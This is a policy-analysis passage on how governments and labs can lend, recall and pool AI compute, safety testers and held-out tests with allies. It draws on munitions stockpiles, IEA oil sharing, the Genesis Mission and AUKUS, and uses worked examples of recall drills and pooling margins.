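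Patriot missiles will take three years or more to replace, according to CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Factories make about 650 of the latest type a year, and half go to allies and partners. Lockheed Martin aims to produce 2,000 a year, but the rocket motors need a special rayon fibre, and the only approved version comes from a factory near Bordeaux, according to Știrile ProTV's *De ce nu pot SUA să producă mai multe rachete Patriot*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A new line there should open in 2028.

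A partner that the lender puts last in one crisis may turn to another supplier before the next. The Pentagon apparently rearranged deliveries of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, to supply American forces before allies. The Straits Times' *US warns allies of missile delivery delays due to shortage* reports that some allies could wait up to five more years for key weapons. Switzerland threatened to buy another system when it learned that its Patriots might be late, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*.

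### Missiles, chips, testers and tests

Unlike a fired missile, GPUs and testers can be used again after a loan, so the Ukraine figures on the years needed to rebuild stocks don't apply to them. The exception is a chip that its holder rents out for its entire useful life.

Exposed tests are much more like missiles, and the CSIS method works for them too. Suppose an institute writes and uses 20 held-out tasks a month, and a partner exposes 60. The institute decides to write 25 a month, and the extra tasks start to arrive nine months later.

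9 + 60 / (25 − 20) = 21 months

If it wrote 30 tests a month, it would recover in 15 months. If it kept writing 20, it would never recover, like the Army with its shells. Secret tests are also as easy to postpone in budget talks as munitions. CSIS notes that munitions lose out to ships and aircraft because they sit in a bunker until there is a war.

An army can stockpile missiles because some types typically last 20 years in storage, but chips lose value relative to newer ones while their owner holds them. For illustration, if each yearly generation did 1.5 times the work of the last, a three-year-old chip would do about 30% as much as a new one (1 / 1.5³). Tests are also getting larger, so a reserve that could run 20 cyber attempts at once with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each could run only one with a limit of 50 million.

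The only good reason to keep chips free is that recalling them from a borrower might take too long. Old chips can still gain in price, as the rise in H100 rents in 2026 shows, but that is no reason to leave them idle, because an owner who lends a chip and gets it back benefits from the rise too.

### How a loan can raise readiness

Lending can also leave the holder better prepared. Ukraine gave the United States a chance to learn about drones. According to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, the United States sent some prototype counter-drone systems there and sped up its own programme, which has since produced several cheap ways to shoot drones down. Similarly, a seconded tester can practise on unfamiliar models and bring back new attacks, if the partner allows the tester to share them.

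Orders that follow a loan can expand production. After the U.S. began transferring artillery shells, the Pentagon planned to raise output to at least 36,000 a month. CSIS's *Is the United States Running out of Weapons to Send to Ukraine?* suggests that officials will accept lower stocks if production is already rising, because replacements will come sooner. It also reports that manufacturers wanted multiyear orders before investing. Production can expand slowly when one supplier delays the rest, as with the Patriot, and CFR's *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* makes the same point about weapons production generally.

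Lending is more likely to expand the supply of test-writing than the supply of chips. A partner that pays for five more writers adds noticeably to what a small institute can produce, and the writers would remain useful after the loan ended. A loan of 200 GPUs will not lead anyone to build a chip factory.

The partner may deal with a threat before it reaches the lender. Suppose an ally asks for four testers for ten working days (40 person-days) to examine an AI tool that both countries use. Their help would cut the chance that a missed fault causes an emergency from 20% to 5%, and the emergency would take the lender 300 person-days to handle. The loan therefore saves the lender 45 person-days on average (0.15 × 300), slightly more than the 40 it uses. But nobody knows those probabilities well, and a lender who wants to please an ally can easily choose ones that favour the loan.

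Most of these benefits arrive months or years later. They don't help with a test due next week, so a holder should not count them when it checks whether it can spare the capacity now.

### A readiness check and a recall drill

A useful check starts with a specific task, such as testing whether a new model can break into a company's network. The holder lists the person-days, GPU-hours, held-out tasks and secure machines the task needs, along with the deadline. It then subtracts its existing commitments from its total capacity, including routine maintenance, test-writing and offers that partners haven't yet taken up. Someone has to be personally responsible for this check before each loan, or it may not happen, as the Army and the Air Force showed.

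A *recall drill* measures how long recall takes, so the holder can use that time instead of the one in the contract. The holder sends a real recall notice on a day the partner doesn't know beforehand, and times each step until the returned capacity is doing useful work. For GPUs, the partner has to save its work and remove its data, and the holder has to install its own software and start a sample test. Staff have to hand over their projects, travel and get their accounts back. If the drills give different times, the holder should plan on the slowest.

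In a hypothetical case, two developers each ask an institute to test a new model within the same ten working days. The institute has 12 cyber testers, but four are on secondment abroad. Each model needs 50 person-days of cyber testing.

| Cyber team | Person-days in the fortnight |
|---|---|
| All 12 testers | 120 |
| Less the four abroad | −40 |
| Less time for maintenance and new tests | −20 |
| Available | 60 |
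| Needed for two models | 100 |

The institute would have had exactly enough to test both models, but because of the loan it can test one properly and barely start on the other.

Under the contract, the four can return in five working days, which would add 20 person-days. If the institute also postponed its maintenance and test-writing, it would have 100 person-days and could finish on time. But a drill last spring took eight days, because the host needed a handover and the testers' accounts had expired. At that speed, the four would add only eight person-days, for a total of 88. All 12 testers would then need one more day to finish.

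The institute should do the same calculation for its equipment. It has only one isolated test network, and each model needs six working days on it, so testing two models takes 12 working days however many testers come home. The eight testers already at home could finish in 12.5 days if they postponed their other work, so recalling the other four would disrupt the ally's work to save half a day. Unless one of those four has a skill that nobody at home can replace, the institute would do better to leave them where they are and ask one of the developers to wait three more working days for its results.

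## Terms for lending and pooling with allies

If two urgent requests arrive while four testers are on loan to an ally, the institute needs to know whether it must give notice before recalling them, whether it can recall two and leave two, and who resolves any objection from the ally. The two governments can settle these terms calmly when they sign the agreement, whereas in an emergency each will be tempted to read a vague agreement in its own favour.

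### Fast recall or reliable access

A holder can help a partner in several ways, some much easier to stop than others.

| Form of help | How fast the lender can withdraw it | What the partner can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Within hours | Very little, unless the contract promises more |
| Reserved hours | At the end of the notice period | The reserved amount until then |
| Hardware sales | Not at all, though it can stop updates and later shipments | The chips, for as long as they stay useful |
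| Jointly funded site | Usually slowly, under a treaty or investment contract | A share of the site, while the owners and the host cooperate |
| Work done on the partner's behalf | Immediately, if the work is unfinished | Results it has already received |

Remote access can end suddenly, as foreign users of Fable 5 learned in June 2026. Hosting the machines locally helps a partner. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that a government can more easily inspect, regulate and negotiate with a company that has already sunk money into its territory. The paper adds that a model running in a local data centre still falls behind unless its foreign provider keeps updating it, so local hardware doesn't make a partner independent.

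The lender wants to be able to withdraw its help quickly, and the partner wants to be sure that it won't. Suppose the small laboratory lends the institute 200 of its 300 spare GPUs, and may at any time have to run its urgent safety test, which it must finish in 20 days. The institute wants to train a model for 60 days and would have to start again if it lost the GPUs. If recalls come at random, once every 90 days on average, and the laboratory gives *n* days' notice, then the institute's chance of finishing is

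e^(−(60 − n) / 90)

| Notice | Laboratory's test takes | Institute's chance of an unbroken run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 days | 51% |
| 5 days | 20 days | 54% |
| 14 days | 26 days | 60% |
| 30 days | 37 days | 72% |
| 60 days | 50 days | 100% |

No notice period suits both the laboratory and the institute. The laboratory can give at most five days' notice, which hardly helps the institute. The institute needs 60 days to be safe, but by then the laboratory would have missed its deadline by a month.

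The institute can avoid most of the problem for training runs by saving its work every day. If the laboratory recalls the GPUs, the institute then loses at most a day of computing, plus the time until the GPUs come back. Daily saves don't help with a service that has to run continuously, such as a model that monitors hospital networks for attacks. For that, the institute needs some GPUs that the laboratory promises not to recall. The laboratory can safely promise the 50 that it doesn't need for its test, and lend the other 150 on condition that it can recall them at once.

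### What to put in the agreement

The most detailed public terms come from the Genesis Mission, an American programme that combines the Energy Department's supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models in one research platform. The president's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), directs the energy secretary to write standard partnership agreements, decide who owns the resulting inventions, set uniform security standards and vet every user. It does not specify a notice period for recalling computing time or guarantee any partner a minimum amount.

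A long loan of compute can outlast the hardware. The Carnegie paper assumes that data centres replace their chips every four years, so a partner that borrows 200 specific chips for five years could spend the last year with obsolete ones. It would do better to ask for a share of the whole system, or for GPU-hours measured in a standard unit.

A percentage share also spreads lost capacity more evenly than a fixed allocation. If a power failure halves a 1,000-GPU system, a partner entitled to 20% gets 100 GPUs and the lender keeps 400, whereas a partner entitled to a fixed 200 still gets 200 and the lender keeps only 300. European countries already divide the LUMI supercomputer in Finland by shares. Half its computing time belongs to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, and the countries that helped pay for it split the other half according to their contributions.

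The recall clause should name the events that justify a recall and the official who can order one. Otherwise, the lender could call any busy week an emergency. The agreement could also cap recalls at, say, two a year, not counting drills, and require the lender to give the partner extra hours later for any recall beyond that.

Security conditions usually allow the lender to cut off access without notice. Defence agreements commonly let the lender monitor how the partner uses what it receives, forbid the partner to pass it on, and allow either side to terminate. A partner should therefore ask for a list of the breaches that lead to an immediate cut-off, and for a chance to correct minor ones.

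Partners can contribute money or equipment, or invest in their own countries. When Japan joined the Genesis Mission in June 2026, it and the United States each committed $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said the commitments reflected computing, data, facilities and expertise. Much of the money may therefore never pass between the two countries.

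The United Arab Emirates accepted a different kind of matching in its 2025 deal with Washington. The deal provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). The White House said at the time that the Emirates had also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. This promise adds to the lender's capacity, which a simple payment would not do during a chip shortage.

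Finally, the terms need a way to resolve disputes. The Genesis order expressly creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a partner must get any such rights from its own agreement. For a loan of GPUs, a workable procedure is for the partner to return the chips first and dispute the recall afterwards, before an arbitrator who can award lost hours. If the partner could keep the chips while it appealed, recall would take longer.

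### When pooling saves capacity

In a pool, two partners promise to cover each other's peaks instead of each holding a full reserve. Suppose each partner's peak demand has a standard deviation of 1,000 GPUs, and each accepts a 5% risk of running short. Without pooling, each needs, as before, a safety margin of 1.645 × 1,000 = 1,645 GPUs above its average peak, or 3,290 in total.

If they pool, one margin has to cover their combined demand. Its standard deviation depends on the *correlation* between their peaks, r, which is 0 if the peaks are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together:

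combined standard deviation = √(1,000² + 1,000² + 2 × r × 1,000 × 1,000)

| Arrangement | Total margin | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reserves | 3,290 | None |
| Pool, independent peaks | 2,326 | 964 GPUs (29%) |
| Pool, correlation of 0.8 | 3,121 | 169 GPUs (5%) |

When partners' demand for GPUs peaks independently, one is often quiet while the other is busy. When their demand has a correlation of 0.8, they usually need the GPUs at the same time, so pooling saves very little. Allies who expect to face the same cyberattacks and test the same new models are probably closer to this level of correlation. They can save more by pooling work that peaks at different times, such as weather forecasting in one country and tax processing in another.

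A large holder can often cover a small ally with few extra GPUs. If the ally's demand has a standard deviation of 200 GPUs, it needs a margin of 329 on its own. If the two pool and their peaks are independent, they need a combined margin of 1,678 GPUs, which is 33 more than the large holder would keep alone. With a correlation of 0.8, they need 273 more than the large holder would keep alone, so pooling saves only 56 GPUs.

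These figures assume that each partner can use the other's GPUs immediately. If it takes a week to move the data and get legal permission, the pool can't help with a three-day emergency, and each partner still needs its own reserve for the first week. Both partners also still have to pay for enough GPUs to meet their average peaks, so pooling saves money only on the spare GPUs they hold above that level.

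The same arithmetic applies to testers if they have similar skills. It doesn't work well for held-out tests, because each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

### Lessons from sharing oil

A pool will sometimes run short, and its members need to know beforehand how to divide what is left. Oil-importing countries wrote a rule for this when they founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo.

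Each member must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net oil imports. Sharing can begin when the whole group, or a single member, loses at least 7% of its normal supply. If the group loses 7% to 12%, every member must first cut its consumption by 7%. A larger loss raises the cut to 10%. The members then cover the remaining shortfall from their stocks, in proportion to the stocks each must hold. Members with more oil than the formula allows them send the excess to those with less.

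Suppose countries A and B each normally use 1,000 barrels a day and have equal stock obligations. B loses 200 barrels, 10% of the group's supply. Each country must cut its consumption to 930 barrels, or 1,860 in total. Only 1,800 are arriving, so each takes 30 from its stocks and has a right to 900 of the arriving barrels. A has 1,000 and B has 800, so A sends 100 to B. Both end up with 930, although only B lost any oil.

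By the end of 2022, the members had never used this formula. Sweden asked for help under it in 1979, after the Iranian revolution disrupted supplies, but the IEA did not activate the system. Instead, members had released oil from their stocks together five times: during the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan war in 2011, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. They did not have to decide how much oil each country should get, because the extra oil went onto the world market and lowered the price for everyone.

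That would work badly for compute. If allies released a million GPU-hours onto the rental market in a crisis, the hours would go to the highest bidders, who might be advertisers rather than hospitals. A compute pool would need officials to decide who gets what, which is the part of the oil system that its members avoided using.

The trigger would also be harder to define. Customs and refinery records show when a country has lost oil. An AI emergency is more likely to be a sudden increase in need, and the country that wants the GPUs would measure that need itself. Members could tie the trigger to an event that others can confirm, such as an attack that two national cyber agencies have verified.

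The obligation to hold oil stocks adapts better to compute, provided members keep their reserved chips in use. Each member could promise to keep, say, 10% of its GPUs on work that it can interrupt within a day. The others could check this with an unannounced drill, which is easier than inspecting underground oil tanks.

### AUKUS and the Genesis Mission

AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, began with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second part, Pillar II, covers technologies such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous vehicles. Sofi (2026) complained in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, a March article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, that the Genesis Mission had shut out Australia and the United Kingdom.

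The Genesis order gives detailed instructions for partnerships with outside organisations, but its only sentence on international collaboration tells officials to look for opportunities "to the extent appropriate". All 24 organisations that signed collaboration agreements in December 2025 were American. Sofi argues that Britain and Australia need machines on this scale to train military models, for example to interpret sonar. Their alternatives are slow or awkward. Britain aims to have a new exascale supercomputer by 2027, and Australia is building a top-secret cloud with Amazon that should start the same year.

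Sofi proposes to give AUKUS governments the same kind of contract that American companies get, a *cooperative research and development agreement*. It sets out what an outside body and a federal laboratory each contribute and who owns the results. The allies would have advance approval for agreed priorities such as quantum computing. Officials would review exploratory projects one by one and notify Congress of very large allocations. Australia would own any model trained on its submarine data and decide who else could have it.

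This may not require a new order, because the section on partnerships refers to "external partners" without limiting them to American ones. But they must comply with classification and export-control rules, which would rule out some allied researchers and delay others.

Sofi's complaint is now partly out of date. Three months later, Japan became the first foreign partner, with 11 joint teams that can use both the Energy Department's machines and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. According to FedScoop, the agreement gives each country's researchers the same permissions as the other's own researchers, although officials were still discussing how to share important data. Gil expected to announce more partners in 2026 and said they would be strong allies that shared American values on scientific integrity and democracy.

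Britain has moved closer too. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) announced in September that its SUNRISE machine would link to a platform at Princeton. However, the two laboratories signed only a declaration of intent "to explore linking" them, according to RTTNews' *British, US Fusion Supercomputers To Be Linked Across Atlantic* (2026). It is unclear whether Britain or Australia has since become a full Genesis partner.

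Neither arrangement gives AUKUS what Sofi wants. The Japanese teams work on civilian subjects such as fusion, materials and particle physics, whereas a sonar model would contain military secrets. The United States and Australia don't recognise each other's security clearances, so each researcher would need vetting twice. Sofi thinks the data problem can be handled by extending existing security procedures, but also wants technical safeguards that stop the United States from looking at Australian data on American machines. Such safeguards would be hard to provide on hardware that Australia doesn't own.

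*Confidential computing*, which CNAS recommends, would help by keeping data encrypted even while a chip is processing them, so the owner of the machine can't read them. But the owner can still turn the machine off.

Limited capacity is another argument against admitting more allies. Twenty federal agencies have joined the mission, and its list of research challenges has grown from 26 to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department alone plans to contribute more than $1.3 billion next fiscal year and will presumably expect computing time in return. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium* (2026) describes the mission's consortium of laboratories, companies and universities, whose members will also have their own projects.

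However, new members bring resources as well as requests. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. Sofi does not estimate how many GPU-hours the AUKUS projects would need, so it is impossible to say whether they would noticeably delay anyone. The United States could start with unclassified projects on interruptible time, which would disrupt its own work little and show how much compute the allies use.

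### Building in allied countries

The United States could help allies build more compute instead of lending them compute located in America. Carnegie and CNAS recommend this, mainly because American data centres face electricity shortages, slow permitting and local opposition.

The Carnegie paper calls for a loose "compute coalition" of democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Members would approve one another's investments faster, coordinate on critical minerals and research AI safety together. In the paper's financial model, speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled.

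CNAS would sort partners by trust. The most advanced training would stay in the United States and its closest allies, while other partners would get less powerful computing. For the closest allies, *Global Compute and National Security* suggests a frontier data centre in the Australian outback, modelled on Pine Gap, a secret facility that the United States and Australia have run jointly under a 1966 treaty. Australia would provide land and energy, and Britain would provide researchers.

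The case depends on which shortage is holding back construction. In 2025, when CNAS wrote that report, it was mainly electricity. By May 2026, CNAS was arguing that chips had become the tighter limit. A data centre in Australia would draw on the same supply of chips as one in Texas, so building there would ease a power shortage but wouldn't add computing capacity if chips were the limit.

Most allies are also no faster at building data centres at present. Carnegie estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Of the ten countries it studied, only the Emirates were quicker than the United States, at 22 months, and that estimate doesn't account for the war with Iran. The argument for building with allies is stronger as insurance against American delays. If American projects took a year longer,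 the United States would fall behind Finland, Canada and India in Carnegie's ranking of where a data centre is most profitable.

Building abroad also means giving up some control. Carnegie tells potential hosts that even a single-digit share of the world's compute would give them influence, if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. An American official may see that as a reason not to build there. A third country can also attack the sites, as Iran did in March 2026 when it struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Spreading sites across several stable allies reduces both risks. The Diffusion Rule also limited them by requiring American companies to keep most of their computing power in the United States.

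Some chips may end up with rivals. CNAS cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024. It wants chips that can report their location, but says this technology still needs development. Location reports would not reveal a Chinese company that rented the chips legally through a local firm, so a host would also have to check its customers.

A partner that expects help may also stop investing. In the pool with independent peaks, the two members should each hold a margin of 1,163 GPUs. If one holds only 400, the pool's total falls to 1,563 and its risk of running short rises from 5% to about 13%. The partner that cut back saves the cost of 763 GPUs but suffers only part of the harm. Complaints about allies that underinvest are familiar from defence, where the United States spent 3.4% of its national income in 2024 and EU countries averaged 1.9%.

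Governments may invest less in capacity they expect to borrow, but they also invest to have something to offer. Britain spends far more on its AI safety-testing institute than the United States does on its own, although it could have left the testing to the country where the laboratories are. An agreement can encourage such investment by tying each member's guaranteed share to what it contributes, as on the LUMI supercomputer.

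### How partners respond to unreliable access

A partner that doubts a lender's promises can buy its own capacity, even if that costs more. Suppose an agency can rent computing for $10 million a year or own it for $13 million, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $40 million. Owning is worth the extra $3 million if the agency thinks the annual chance of a cut-off is above 7.5% (3 / 40). One cut-off can push its estimate above that level, and a few years of reliable service may not bring it back below.

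European governments were already worried before the Fable 5 shutdown. Poland's deputy prime minister called the Diffusion Rule "incomprehensible", and the Dutch parliament voted for a national cloud under Dutch control. In an April 2025 plan, the European Commission warned that "excessive dependence on non-EU infrastructure" could endanger economic security. It also announced the Cloud and AI Development Act, a proposed law meant to help at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

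The law could cost taxpayers little if it speeds up permits and grid connections, since companies would pay for most of the buildings and chips. Carnegie's figures suggest that speeding these up would also do more good than subsidies. The EU's separate plan for AI "gigafactories" does need public money. InvestAI, the EU's investment programme, aims to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five of these sites, each with around 100,000 chips. All five would have about 500,000 chips, as many as the Emirates may import in one year under their deal.

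Progress has been slow. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. By December, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 chips, about as many as one gigafactory would hold, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. By June 2026, no one had started building. Until the sites open, European users will keep renting compute, mostly from the companies whose reliability worries them.

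India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of $1.24 billion. It originally planned to procure 10,000 GPUs, but the money also has to pay for training, start-ups and several other aims. Renting 10,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for a year would cost $876 million at Carnegie's assumed price of $10 an hour per chip, though India could use cheaper chips. The mission is small beside private plans such as that of the Indian conglomerate Reliance, which reportedly intends to spend $20 billion to $30 billion on a three-gigawatt data centre.

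Reliance's site would use Nvidia chips too, so India would still depend on American export policy. Owning chips protects a country from a laboratory or cloud company that cuts off its access, but not from a government that refuses to license the next generation. CNAS fears that worries about this dependence will eventually create demand for a non-American supply chain. None exists yet for the most advanced chips, and building one would cost far more than any of these programmes.

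A country that borrows compute can own just enough for the services it could not interrupt, such as defending its power grid, and rent the rest on whatever terms it can get. Its own machines would also give it something to trade. Japan could offer American researchers time on Fugaku, while a country with no supercomputer would have had to find something else the Americans wanted.
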